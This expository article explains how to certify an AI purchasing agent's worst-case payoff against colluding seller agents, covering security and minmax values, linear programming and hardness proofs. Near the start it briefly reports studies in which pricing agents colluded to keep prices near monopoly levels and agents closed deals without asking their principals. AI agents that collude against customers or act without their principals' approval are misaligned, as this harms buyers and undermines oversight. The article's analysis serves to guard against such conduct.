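# Certifying an AI agent's worst-case payoff against a coalition: what can be computed, what is intractable, and what neural networks change

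## The game, the coalition and two worst-case values

A worst-case guarantee for an AI agent is a lower bound on its expected payoff that holds whatever the other agents do. Game theory has two standard measures of the worst that opponents can inflict: the security value and the minmax value. They are equal when there is a single opponent but can differ when there are two or more, so anyone guaranteeing an agent's performance has to know which value the guarantee is based on.

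AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts, and firms are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought, sold and haggled on behalf of 69 employees for a week. In the run that led to real exchanges, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking the people they represented for approval. Anthropic says it did not make this market especially competitive or adversarial, but a firm whose agent buys from other firms' agents cannot assume the same conditions.

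Suppose a purchasing agent buys a component from two suppliers, each with its own selling agent. The sellers may act together even if nobody tells them to. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of pricing agents running on the language model GPT-6-Luna competed in five simulated markets where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three of the markets both sellers settled near the monopoly price, and in the other two they stayed above it. Collusion seems to be harder with more sellers. In the simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which used a smaller DeepSeek model, two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion, while five sellers never reached it within 1,000.

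Simulations provide only weak evidence for predicting whether two particular sellers will collude. A worst-case guarantee doesn't need that prediction, because it assumes that the sellers care only about lowering the buyer's payoff. This assumption is pessimistic, since real sellers want profit and will rarely hurt a customer at their own expense. But a guarantee that holds against purely hostile sellers also holds against sellers with milder motives. The operator could then tell the finance department that the agent will secure, on average, at least a stated share of the possible savings, however the sellers behave.

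### Players, actions and payoffs

The *protected agent*, or player 1, is the agent whose payoff the operator wants to guarantee. The other players form the *coalition*. Each player has a finite list of *actions*, such as bids or choices of supplier, and all players choose at the same time. A *payoff function*, u₁, assigns player 1 a number for every combination of actions. By assumption, the coalition's members want only to make u₁ small, so the analysis leaves out their own profits. Payoffs run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), except where noted in an example.

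An *explicit game* is a game written out as a full table, with one payoff for each combination of actions. If each player has ten actions, the table has 1,000 entries for a buyer and two sellers, and ten billion for a buyer and nine sellers. An algorithm's speed on an explicit game is measured relative to the size of this table, so even a "fast" algorithm can take far too long when there are many players.

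A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as playing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. When every player draws an action separately, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) models play this way. In an *independent coalition*, members draw separately. They may agree beforehand on the probabilities each will use, but they cannot make one draw depend on another. In a *coordinated coalition*, members share random bits that the protected agent cannot see, so one coin flip can determine all their actions.

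A *best response* is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. At least one best response is always a single action, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

### Who commits first

Both worst-case values come from the same payoff table but differ in which side must fix its mixed strategy before the other replies.

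For the *security value*, also called the maxmin value, the protected agent commits first. It chooses a mixed strategy σ₁, the coalition learns the probabilities (though not the action that the agent then draws), and the coalition picks the actions that hurt most. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, write it for a game with l players as

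security value = max over σ₁ of [ min over a₂, …, aₗ of E u₁(σ₁, a₂, …, aₗ) ],

where a₂ to aₗ are the coalition's actions and E stands for the expected value. The inner minimum runs over plain actions, since a coalition that already knows σ₁ gains nothing by randomising. It gains nothing from shared random bits either. The security value is therefore the same against independent and coordinated coalitions.

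For the *minmax value*, also called the threat value, the order is reversed. The members of an independent coalition fix their mixed strategies σ₂ to σₗ, the protected agent learns the probabilities, and it plays a best response:

minmax value = min over σ₂, …, σₗ of [ max over a₁ of E u₁(a₁, σ₂, …, σₗ) ].

The protected agent moves last in the definition of the minmax value, so this value is never below the security value. For any agent strategy and any coalition strategies, the resulting payoff is at least what the agent's strategy guarantees and at most what the agent could get by best-responding to the coalition. Every guarantee is therefore at most every best-response payoff, so the highest guarantee (the security value) is at most the lowest best-response payoff (the minmax value).

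The operator of the purchasing agent needs very little information to use the security value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a maxmin strategy depends only on a player's own payoffs, so the buyer does not need to know the sellers' costs or goals. They also stress that the guaranteed minimum is not the payoff a player should expect, which depends on what the others do. By contrast, the agent can count on the minmax value only if it knows the probabilities with which each seller acts, perhaps from long observation of selling software that does not change, and only if the sellers randomize independently.

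The minmax value also measures how severely the other players can punish a player. In a repeated game, where the same players meet again and again, the others can agree to hold a player to its minmax value if it breaks an arrangement. Borgs and colleagues therefore call the players' minmax values, taken together, the threat point.

### A game of two letters

The two values differ in a small game. The protected agent, a purchasing agent, must place its order on one of two trading platforms, A or B, and cannot try the other afterwards. Its two opponents are the sellers' agents, and each picks one platform to avoid. The protected agent gets 0 if both opponents avoid the platform it chose, because the order then fails, and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is therefore the probability that the order goes through.

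| Protected agent | Sellers: A, A | Sellers: A, B | Sellers: B, A | Sellers: B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent commits first and plays A with probability x. The agent gets 1 − x if both sellers answer with A, and x if both answer with B. The sellers choose whichever is smaller, so the agent does best by making the two equal at x = 1/2, which gives a security value of 1/2.

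Now the sellers commit first and draw independently, one playing A with probability p and the other with probability q. The agent gets 1 − pq from A and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from B, and it takes the larger. To lower both payoffs, the sellers need pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to both be large. The product of these two terms is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The smaller term is therefore at most 1/4, so the agent can always get at least 3/4. If each seller tosses a fair coin, the agent gets exactly 3/4, so this is the minmax value. Hansen and colleagues derive the same value for games of this form.

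If the sellers flip separate coins, they choose different letters half of the time, and the order then goes through wherever the buyer placed it. If they instead secretly flip one shared coin, both playing A on heads and B on tails, their letters always match. The buyer's expected payoff is then 1/2 whichever letter it chooses, down from 3/4 with separate coins.

The agent cannot guarantee 3/4 by itself. If it tosses a fair coin and both sellers happen to pick A every time, its payoff is 1/2, even though the sellers have shared no random bits. To do better, it would have to notice that they always pick A and switch to B.

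The names vary between papers. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), the "minimax value" is defined with punishing players who can correlate their actions, so it would be 1/2 in the two-letter game. Other work defines the value from the coalition's side, as a team's maxmin value. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe a version with pennies, where a team of two scores 1 only if both its pennies match the opponent's. With separate draws, the team can guarantee at most 1/4, which is 1 minus the agent's 3/4 in the two-letter game.

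### One opponent and several

With a single opponent, it does not matter who commits first. If the two-letter game had only one seller, the buyer's order would fail whenever that seller picked the buyer's letter. Whoever committed first would choose a letter by tossing a fair coin, and the value would be 1/2 either way. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that the security value equals the minmax value in every finite game between two players with directly opposed interests.

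Plotting the two-letter game shows where the argument fails with two opponents. Each plan of the sellers gives a pair of numbers, the buyer's payoff from A and its payoff from B. The pair is (0, 1) if both sellers play A, (1, 0) if both play B, and (1, 1) if they split. A coordinated coalition can produce any weighted average of these points, so its possible pairs fill a triangle. The buyer will choose the letter with the larger payoff, so the best point for the sellers is (1/2, 1/2), the middle of the triangle's lower edge. An independent coalition can reach all three corners but not every point between them. The lower edge of its region bends upwards between (0, 1) and (1, 0), passing through (3/4, 3/4), which is the best point this coalition can reach.

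A mixed strategy of the buyer corresponds to a straight line in this picture. If the buyer plays A with probability x, it guarantees itself c if every reachable pair (s, t) satisfies xs + (1 − x)t ≥ c. In the triangle, x = 1/2 and c = 1/2 work, and the line runs along the lower edge, so the guarantee equals the value at the sellers' best point. In the bent region, no line works for c = 3/4, because the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) would require both 1 − x and x to be at least 3/4, which is impossible.

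Von Neumann's theorem needs a region without such a dent. A single opponent always provides one because it can randomise between any two of its plans. A coordinated coalition does too, because it acts as one player whose actions are combinations of its members' actions. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to show that the lowest payoff to which a coordinated coalition can hold a player equals the highest payoff the player can guarantee by committing first. An operator who quotes the security value has therefore, in effect, already allowed for hidden coordination.

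With two opponents, the two worst-case values differ only when the coalition has to be unpredictable and coordinated at the same time. Buck and colleagues compare two versions of a game in which three players each show "one" or "two". In "odd man out", a player whose choice differs from the other two pays one unit to each of them. A coalition whose members secretly share the same random choice holds the third player to an average of −1, while one whose members randomize separately can do no better than 0. In "odd man in", the odd player instead receives one unit from each of the others. The coalition can then have one member always show "one" and the other always show "two", so it needs no randomness and both values are −1.

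When the protected side is also a team, its members can lack shared randomness too. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani measure the difference in value between the two orders of commitment for two teams of equal size, which they describe as the benefit of committing last.

### Terms for computational difficulty

A well-defined value can still be hard to calculate for a large table. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. *Exponential time*, such as 2ⁿ, grows far faster. *Quasi-polynomial time*, such as n raised to the power log₂ n, lies between the two. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

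The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example is three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether each point in a network of points and links can be coloured red, green or blue so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A computer can easily check a proposed colouring, but it may need a very long search to find one.

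A *reduction* is an efficient translation from one problem into another. If every network can be turned quickly into a game whose value shows whether a three-colouring exists, then a fast method for finding the value would also give a fast method for three-colouring. So if three-colouring is hard, finding the game's value must be hard too. Borgs and colleagues use a reduction from three-colouring in their proof about the minmax value.

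A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Decades of search have not produced such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that none exists; this is the open question of P versus NP. NP-hardness applies to a whole family of inputs, so particular games, like the two-letter game, can still be easy to solve by hand.

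The minmax value can be irrational even when every payoff is an integer. Hansen and colleagues give a game with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 whose minmax value is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. Researchers therefore often ask for an estimate within a given *additive error*, the distance between the estimate and the true value when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The tolerance may be a constant such as 0.01, or it may shrink as the game grows. For example, if n is the number of actions per player, a tolerance of 3/n² is 0.03 for ten actions and 0.0003 for a hundred. An algorithm that can achieve a constant tolerance may therefore be unable to achieve a shrinking one.

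For a guarantee, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose an analyst of the two-letter game tries sellers who each play A with probability 0.6. The buyer's best response is B, which earns 0.84, so the analyst's estimate of the minmax value is 0.09 too high. Any trial strategies for the sellers give an estimate of at least 3/4, so a search that stops early can overstate the agent's worst-case payoff. Trial strategies for the buyer give lower bounds instead. If the buyer plays A with probability 0.6, its payoff is at least 0.4 whatever the sellers do. This bound is below the best possible 1/2, but it is valid, and anyone with the payoff table can confirm it by checking the four columns. A *certificate* is a proved lower bound of this kind that a third party can check and that comes with its assumptions stated.

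## Computing a guarantee for one agent

An operator can guarantee a payoff for one agent by choosing a mixed strategy for it and finding the lowest expected payoff that strategy can earn, whatever the other players do. The highest such guarantee is the agent's security value. If the game is given explicitly as a payoff table, a computer can find this value quickly, and anyone with the table can check the answer by multiplying and adding.

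In a slightly larger purchasing game, two sellers each have one batch of a component, and each sends it either to its own web shop or to a marketplace that both use. Simultaneously, the purchasing agent chooses to order from shop 1, shop 2 or the marketplace. A shop order earns the buyer 0.9 of the possible savings if that shop has stock. A marketplace order earns 0.6 if at least one seller has stock there. An order earns nothing if there is no stock where it is placed. The column headings list seller 1's choice first.

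| Protected agent | Shop, Shop | Shop, Market | Market, Shop | Market, Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Marketplace | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No single action guarantees anything here, since every row contains a zero. The agent has to randomise.

### Checking a fixed strategy

Suppose the agent orders from each shop with probability 0.2 and on the marketplace with probability 0.6. If both sellers stock their shops, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36. The same calculation for the other three columns gives 0.54, 0.54 and 0.36. The strategy guarantees the smallest of these four payoffs, 0.36. Choosing each of the three actions with equal probability guarantees only 0.2, which is the agent's expected payoff when both sellers use the marketplace.

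Four sums are enough even though the sellers have infinitely many mixed strategies. However the sellers randomise, the agent's expected payoff is an average of the four column payoffs, weighted by the probability of each column, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. If each seller tosses a fair coin, for instance, the agent gets (0.36 + 0.54 + 0.54 + 0.36)/4 = 0.45, which is above the worst column's 0.36. If the sellers share a coin, only the weights change, so the payoff still cannot fall below 0.36.

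The 0.36 is an average over the agent's random draws, so the agent can save less on a single order. If both sellers stock their shops every time, it saves nothing on 60% of its orders and 0.9 on each of the others. The guarantee also requires each draw to stay private. Sellers who could predict the draws, say from a poorly chosen random seed, could hold the agent's savings to zero on every order.

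### The linear program

Checking a strategy is easy, but the operator also wants the best one. The difficulty in computing the security value directly is that its formula contains a minimum inside a maximum, and the agent's unknown probabilities multiply the coalition's. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) removes the inner minimum by adding one variable, v, for the guaranteed payoff. Instead of asking which column is worst, the method requires every column to pay at least v and then makes v as large as possible. For a game with l players, where x(a₁) is the probability that the agent gives to its action a₁, this becomes

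maximise v

subject to Σ x(a₁) · u₁(a₁, a₂, …, aₗ) ≥ v for every joint action (a₂, …, aₗ),

Σ x(a₁) = 1, and x(a₁) ≥ 0 for every a₁,

where both sums run over the agent's actions. This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. The payoffs are fixed numbers from the table, and no two unknowns multiply each other. The coalition's size affects only the number of constraints. As Hansen and colleagues note, the security value of a game with many players easily reduces to the two-player case: the analyst treats each joint action of the coalition as one action of a single opponent.

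In the purchasing game, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of shop 1, shop 2 and the marketplace. The four columns give four constraints:

0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ ≥ v (Shop, Shop)

0.9x₁ + 0.6x₃ ≥ v (Shop, Market)

0.9x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ v (Market, Shop)

0.6x₃ ≥ v (Market, Market)

The two middle constraints hold whenever the last one does, because probabilities cannot be negative. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1 − x₃, the other two constraints become 0.9(1 − x₃) ≥ v and 0.6x₃ ≥ v. Raising x₃ tightens the first and loosens the second, so v is largest when the two left-hand sides are equal, which gives x₃ = 0.6 and v = 0.36. The agent can divide the remaining 0.4 between the shops in any way without changing the guarantee. An even split is sensible because it gives a payoff of 0.54 in both middle columns, whereas putting all 0.4 on shop 1 would give 0.72 in one and only 0.36 in the other.

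No strategy can guarantee more than 0.36. Adding 0.4 times the first constraint to 0.6 times the last gives 0.36x₁ + 0.36x₂ + 0.36x₃ ≥ v, and since the probabilities sum to 1, v cannot exceed 0.36. Every linear program has a second one, its *dual*, whose solution supplies multipliers like these. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) observes that in a two-player game, the dual solution contains the opponent's best strategy. Here the opponent is the pair of sellers, and the multipliers describe a plan in which both stock their shops with probability 0.4 and both use the marketplace with probability 0.6. The sellers can carry out this plan only if they share random bits.

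The proof that the agent cannot guarantee more than 0.36 used only two of the four columns. More generally, a result of Shapley and Snow that Hansen and colleagues use shows that if the agent has k actions, a single opponent needs at most k of its own actions for a best plan. Even if a coalition has a million joint actions, a proof needs at most ten of them to show that an agent with ten actions cannot improve its guarantee. Proving that the guarantee holds takes more work, because it requires checking every column.

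A third party can check a certificate without trusting the software that produced it. Suppose a solver with a rounding problem returns probabilities of 0.199, 0.199 and 0.602. The agent's payoff in the worst column is then 0.3582, which is a valid guarantee whatever the solver did wrong. The operator should therefore publish the strategy and the table along with the guarantee, and should calculate the guarantee from the strategy the agent will actually use.

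### The minmax value is not a promise

The minmax value of this game is 0.45. If each seller tosses a fair coin, every action earns the buyer exactly 0.45 in expectation, because each shop has stock half of the time and the marketplace has stock three quarters of the time. Sellers who randomise independently can't push the buyer's payoff any lower. If either seller stocks its shop with probability at least 1/2, the buyer can order from that shop and expect at least 0.45. Otherwise, both sellers stock the marketplace with probability above 1/2, so it has stock more than three quarters of the time and the buyer can expect more than 0.45 by ordering there.

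A vendor's safety report might state that the agent "will earn at least 0.45 against any two sellers who do not coordinate". The argument above does not establish this, because it let the buyer choose its action after learning each seller's probabilities. If the agent must order without knowing them, no mixed strategy guarantees it more than 0.36. For example, if it expects the sellers to toss coins, always ordering on the marketplace is as good as any other strategy, but it then earns nothing when both sellers stock their shops.

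As in the two-letter game, the sellers can do this damage without coordinating. Two sellers who each prefer their own shop limit the best mixed strategy described above to 0.36. An agent that meets the same sellers many times might learn their habits, but repeated play needs a separate analysis.

Quoting the minmax value as a guarantee is the first error to look for in a report of this kind, partly because ordinary testing can miss it. With a single opponent, the minmax value equals the highest payoff the agent can guarantee, so software that confuses the two gives correct answers on every two-player example. A reviewer can find the mistake by asking for the agent's mixed strategy and computing its payoff in each column. If the lowest of these payoffs is below the advertised number, the number is wrong. If the vendor can only describe how the agent would respond to various opponents, and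 has no strategy to show, the report doesn't contain a guarantee for the agent.

### Assumptions that raise the guarantee

An operator who finds 0.36 too low can try to restrict the coalition's options. Suppose a contract obliges the sellers to keep at least one batch on the marketplace. That removes the column in which both stock their shops, so the agent can guarantee 0.6 by always ordering on the marketplace. But if the sellers break the contract, this strategy earns nothing, whereas the original one would still have earned 0.36.

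Assumptions about motives can serve the same purpose. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (Zhang and Morsky, 2024) studies a partly malicious opponent, which first secures a minimum payoff for itself and then does as much harm as it can. The method finds every mixed strategy that guarantees the opponent this minimum whatever the defender does. These strategies form a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners. The corners replace the opponent's plain actions in the linear program, since every other permitted strategy is a weighted average of them.

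In the paper's numerical example, the defender's payoffs range from −90 to 85, and its ordinary security value is −33.48. If the opponent insists on at least about −53.89 for itself, the defender's guarantee rises to about −31.73, a gain of 1% of the payoff range. The improved strategy plays the defender's first action with probability 0.54 and its third with probability 0.46. If the opponent ignores its own minimum and always plays its third action, this strategy gives the defender about −34.1, which is worse than the ordinary security value. The method also requires knowing the opponent's payoffs. A buyer, for example, would have to know what its sellers earn from each outcome, which sellers have good reason to hide. For a gain this modest, the ordinary security value looks like the better basis for a certificate.

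### How quickly the table grows

The linear program grows with the payoff table. If each of l players has n actions, the table has nˡ entries, and the program has one constraint for each of the coalition's nˡ⁻¹ joint actions. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that, for two-player games, a computer can find a maxmin strategy in polynomial time only if it can write down the linear program in polynomial time.

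| Actions per player | Sellers | Constraints | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 9 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 100 | 3 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 100 | 5 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

NVIDIA says its solver, which runs on processors the company sells, can handle millions of variables and constraints. If so, it could compute a guarantee for a buyer with ten actions against six sellers with ten actions each, and perhaps against seven. The real limit may be lower, because the solver relies on methods for sparse problems, in which most of the numbers are zero, and a payoff table may have few zeros.

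Price choices make the table grow even faster. If a buyer and two sellers can each name any price from $0 to $10 in whole cents, each has 1,001 actions, and the table has about a billion entries. Ten-cent steps reduce it to about a million, but the certificate then covers only sellers who price in ten-cent steps, unless the analyst also shows that the prices in between hardly change the buyer's payoff.

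Including only some of the coalition's joint actions saves time but makes the computed guarantee too optimistic, because each missing column removes a constraint from the program. If an analyst leaves out the column in which both sellers stock their shops, the program returns 0.6, as it did with the contract, but without the contract the sellers can still both stock their shops. Leaving out some of the agent's own actions may lower the best guarantee the program finds, but that guarantee is still valid.

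### A faster algorithm that changes little

In November 2026 researchers answered one of the oldest questions about linear programming, whether it has a *strongly polynomial* algorithm. The number of arithmetic operations and comparisons in such an algorithm is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone. Khachiyan had already shown, using the ellipsoid method, that a computer can solve any linear program in polynomial time. But that bound also depends on the number of bits needed to write down the data, as Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. With longer numbers, the ellipsoid method performs more arithmetic operations, and each one takes more work.

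In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming as an outstanding open question. OpenAI released one on November 24, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts it among the big advances in the field. Hansen and colleagues had remarked in 2008 that nobody had a strongly polynomial algorithm for the value of a two-player game, and the new algorithm provides one. Computing the security value reduces to that problem, so the number of arithmetic steps no longer has to grow with the number of digits in the payoffs.

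This changes little for someone preparing a certificate. Savings recorded to three decimal places are short numbers, so it never mattered much that the running time depended on their length. Existing methods are also fast in practice. The simplex method, now nearly 80 years old, can take exponentially long on specially built problems, but Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that "it has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast" (*Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize*, 2025). Barrier methods, the main alternative, usually need between 20 and 200 rounds of calculation regardless of problem size, according to NVIDIA, though each round takes longer on a larger problem. The new algorithm also still has to read the whole table, however large it is.

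### Errors in the payoff table

The payoffs so far have been exact, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past orders or simulations, and errors in the table carry over into the certificate. Overestimates are dangerous because they can make the certified value too high. If no entry is more than δ too high, then no column average is either, because the agent's probabilities sum to 1. The worst column's average is therefore too high by at most δ, and the operator can correct for this by subtracting δ from the computed value. With errors of up to 0.05, the operator should certify 0.31 for the purchasing agent instead of 0.36.

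The bound has to hold for every entry, not just on average. Suppose 11 of the 12 entries are exact, but the agent's true payoff from the marketplace when both sellers use it is 0.2, not 0.6, perhaps because they raise their prices there together. The average error across the table is only about 0.03. But the agent orders on the marketplace with probability 0.6, so its payoff in that column drops from 0.36 to 0.12, and the guarantee drops with it. A hostile coalition would look for such an entry. The linear program makes this worse because it favours the actions whose payoffs look highest, and some look high only because they are overestimates.

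When the payoffs come from simulation, the operator can work out how many runs a given δ requires. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray. For the 12-entry table, it gives about 1,420 runs per entry if the operator wants to be 99% sure that no entry is more than 0.05 too high. The table with six sellers and ten million entries needs only about 4,150 runs per entry, but roughly 41 billion in total. The operator can use fewer runs by choosing a strategy first and then simulating its payoff in each column with fresh data. This takes about 3.7 billion runs for the million columns, and the program can't have exploited errors in the fresh data because it didn't use them to choose the strategy. If a neural network supplies the payoffs, sampling a few of its outputs doesn't bound the rest, so the operator needs a proof about the network itself.

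Sometimes the operator is unsure which of several tables is correct. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* offers a linear program for this case. It draws possible tables from the operator's beliefs, finds the worst column in each, and chooses the strategy that maximises the average of those worst cases. This average is useful for planning, but it isn't a guarantee. Suppose the marketplace pays either 0.6, as before, or only 0.3, and the operator thinks both equally likely. The program again chooses the marketplace with probability 0.6. The worst cases are 0.36 in the first table and 0.18 in the second, so it reports an average of 0.27. If the second table is correct, which the operator thinks has probability one half, the agent is guaranteed only 0.18.

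The operator can fix this by putting the columns of both tables into one program and requiring the same v for all of them. The agent then orders on the marketplace with probability 0.75 and from each shop with probability 0.125, which guarantees 0.225 whichever table is correct. This is less than the average of 0.27 but more than the 0.18 that the other strategy might deliver. A third party can confirm the guarantee by checking eight columns instead of four.

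## Why the minmax value is hard to compute

Linear programming finds the security value quickly, but nobody has a comparably fast method for the minmax value once the coalition has two members. When two opponents randomise separately, the agent's expected payoff contains products of their unknown probabilities, such as pq in the two-letter game, and linear programs do not allow such products. Two reductions show that no polynomial-time method of any kind can compute the value in general unless P equals NP.

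### The threat behind cooperation

Borgs and colleagues came to the problem through repeated games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. According to the *folk theorem*, almost any outcome that pays every player at least its minmax value is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players care enough about later rounds. The players agree on a schedule of actions, and if one departs from it, the others switch permanently to the strategies that hold that player to its minmax value.

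Suppose an arrangement gives a player a payoff of 0.8 per round, and the player could get 1 in a single round by cheating. If the others can then hold it to 0.75 per round, it gains 0.2 once and loses 0.05 in every later round. Cheating doesn't benefit the player overall if it values each round at 80% or more of the one before. But if the others have found only strategies that hold it to 0.85, the player does better by cheating, however patient it is. So the others need to find good punishing strategies as well as agree to use them.

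With two players, the minmax value is easy to compute with a linear program. Borgs and colleagues proved that with three players it is NP-hard. They also showed that avoiding threats does not help, because finding any Nash equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof adds a third player, the "kibitzer", who picks one of the original two players, names a different action for that player, and collects from them whatever the other action would have gained. Every minmax value in the enlarged game is plainly 0, but its equilibria are still hard to find.

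### From three-colouring to a game

The hardness proof for the minmax value turns any network of n points into a three-player game. Each of the two opponents names a point and colours it red, green or blue. The agent picks one of the opponents and guesses which point it named. The agent gets 1 if the guess is correct, if the opponents gave the same point different colours, or if they gave two linked points the same colour. Otherwise it gets 0.

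If the network has a valid three-colouring, the opponents can agree on one beforehand. Each then names a random point and its agreed colour. Their answers never clash, so the agent can win only by guessing an opponent's point, which it does with probability 1/n. The opponents cannot lower the payoff further, because each must name some point with probability at least 1/n, and the agent can guess that point.

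If the network has no valid three-colouring, the agent can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If either opponent names some point with at least that probability, the agent can achieve this by guessing that point. Otherwise, both opponents name every point with probability at least 2/(3n). Any two colour schemes clash somewhere, because two linked points share a colour if the schemes are identical, and some point has two colours if they differ. The opponents name any given pair of points with probability at least 4/(9n²), so their answers clash at least that often. An agent that guesses at random is right with probability 1/n and also gains from clashes when it is wrong. For n of 4 or more, this adds up to at least 1/n + 1/(3n²).

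A network of ten points gives each opponent 30 actions and the agent 20, so the table has 18,000 entries. The minmax value is 0.1 if a valid colouring exists and at least 0.1033 if none does. Any method that always tells two such values apart also solves three-colouring. The gap is 3/N², where N = 3n is the largest number of actions that any player has, and this is the additive error in the theorem. An estimate that can be wrong in either direction must be within half the gap, but the factor of two doesn't affect what follows.

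### Padding the table

An error of 3/N² is a demanding standard for a large game, but Hansen and colleagues show that approximating the minmax value is still NP-hard with a looser tolerance such as 1/√N. They use padding, giving every player many identical copies of each action. An opponent can divide its probability among the copies in any way without affecting anyone's payoff, so the minmax value stays the same.

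Suppose we replace each of the N actions with N³ copies. Each player now has M = N⁴ actions, and the gap is still 3/N², which equals 3/√M. In general, if M = Nᶜ, the gap is 3/M^(2/c). For any fixed ε > 0, a large enough c makes this gap bigger than 1/M^ε. Because c is fixed, the table still grows only polynomially, so approximating the minmax value within 1/M^ε is also NP-hard.

Padding enlarges the table without making the original game any harder, and complexity theory measures both running time and tolerance against the table's size. The gap stays at 3/N² however many copies the players have. It falls below 0.01 once N reaches 18, so padding cannot prove hardness for a constant error such as 0.01. The case against a fast algorithm with constant error needs a further assumption, that cliques planted in random networks are hard to find (Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin, 2012, *Approximating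 the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*).

### The clique reduction

The colouring game gives the agent two actions for every point in the network. Hansen and colleagues wanted to know whether the minmax problem is still hard when the agent has few actions, so they built another game from the k-clique problem. A *k-clique* is a group of k points, or *vertices*, in which every two are linked. Deciding whether a network contains one is NP-hard when k can grow with the network.

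In the clique game, each of the two opponents names a label from 1 to k and a vertex. The agent picks one opponent and guesses its label, so it has 2k actions, however large the network is. A correct guess earns 1. As in the colouring game, the agent also earns 1 if the opponents' answers clash, which can happen in three ways.

| The opponents' answers | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Same label, different vertices | 1 |
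| Different labels, same vertex | 1 |
| Two different vertices with no link between them | 1 |
| Anything else | 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one |

Suppose k = 10 and the network contains a 10-clique. The opponents number the clique's vertices from 1 to 10 beforehand. Each then draws a label at random and names the vertex with that number. They name the same vertex if their labels match and two linked vertices otherwise, so their answers never clash. The agent therefore gets 1 only when it guesses the label, which happens with probability 0.1. It can always get at least 0.1, because each opponent uses some label at least a tenth of the time. The minmax value is therefore 0.1, or 1/k in general.

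Suppose the network contains no 10-clique but the opponents could still hold the agent below 0.1025. This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

Both opponents must use their ten labels almost evenly. If either used some label with probability 0.1025 or more, the agent could guess that label. So any nine of an opponent's labels have a total probability below 0.9225, which leaves more than 0.0775 for the tenth.

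Clashes must also be rare. An agent that guesses a random label is right with probability 0.1 whatever the opponents do, and when it is wrong it still earns 1 if their answers clash. If they clash with probability p, the agent's expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.9p, which is below 0.1025 only if p is less than 1/360, or about 0.0028.

The opponents must therefore agree on a vertex for each label. For example, they both draw label 3 with probability above 0.0775², or about 0.0060. If they then named different vertices at least half the time, those clashes alone would have probability above 0.0030, which is too high. So they name the same vertex more than half the time. Since they draw separately, this is possible only if they share a favourite vertex for label 3 that each names with probability above 1/2.

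Each of the ten labels therefore has a favourite vertex. The network has no 10-clique, so for some two labels, say 3 and 7, the favourites are either the same vertex or two vertices without a link. The answers clash whenever one opponent draws label 3, the other draws label 7, and each names the favourite vertex of the label they drew. Each opponent draws a given label and names its favourite with probability above 0.0775/2, and either opponent can be the one with label 3. The probability of such a clash is therefore above 2 × (0.0775/2)², or about 0.0030, which again exceeds 0.0028. So the opponents cannot hold the agent below 0.1025.

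The same steps work for every k of 5 or more and give a minmax value of at least 1/k + 1/(4k²) when the network has no k-clique. They narrowly fail for k = 4, where the guaranteed probability of the clashes in the last step is 0.0206, below the limit of 0.0208.

For a network of 100 vertices and k = 10, the table has 20 million entries, which a modern computer can easily store. Searching for a 10-clique by trying every group of ten vertices would take about 17 trillion checks.

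### What this means for a guarantee

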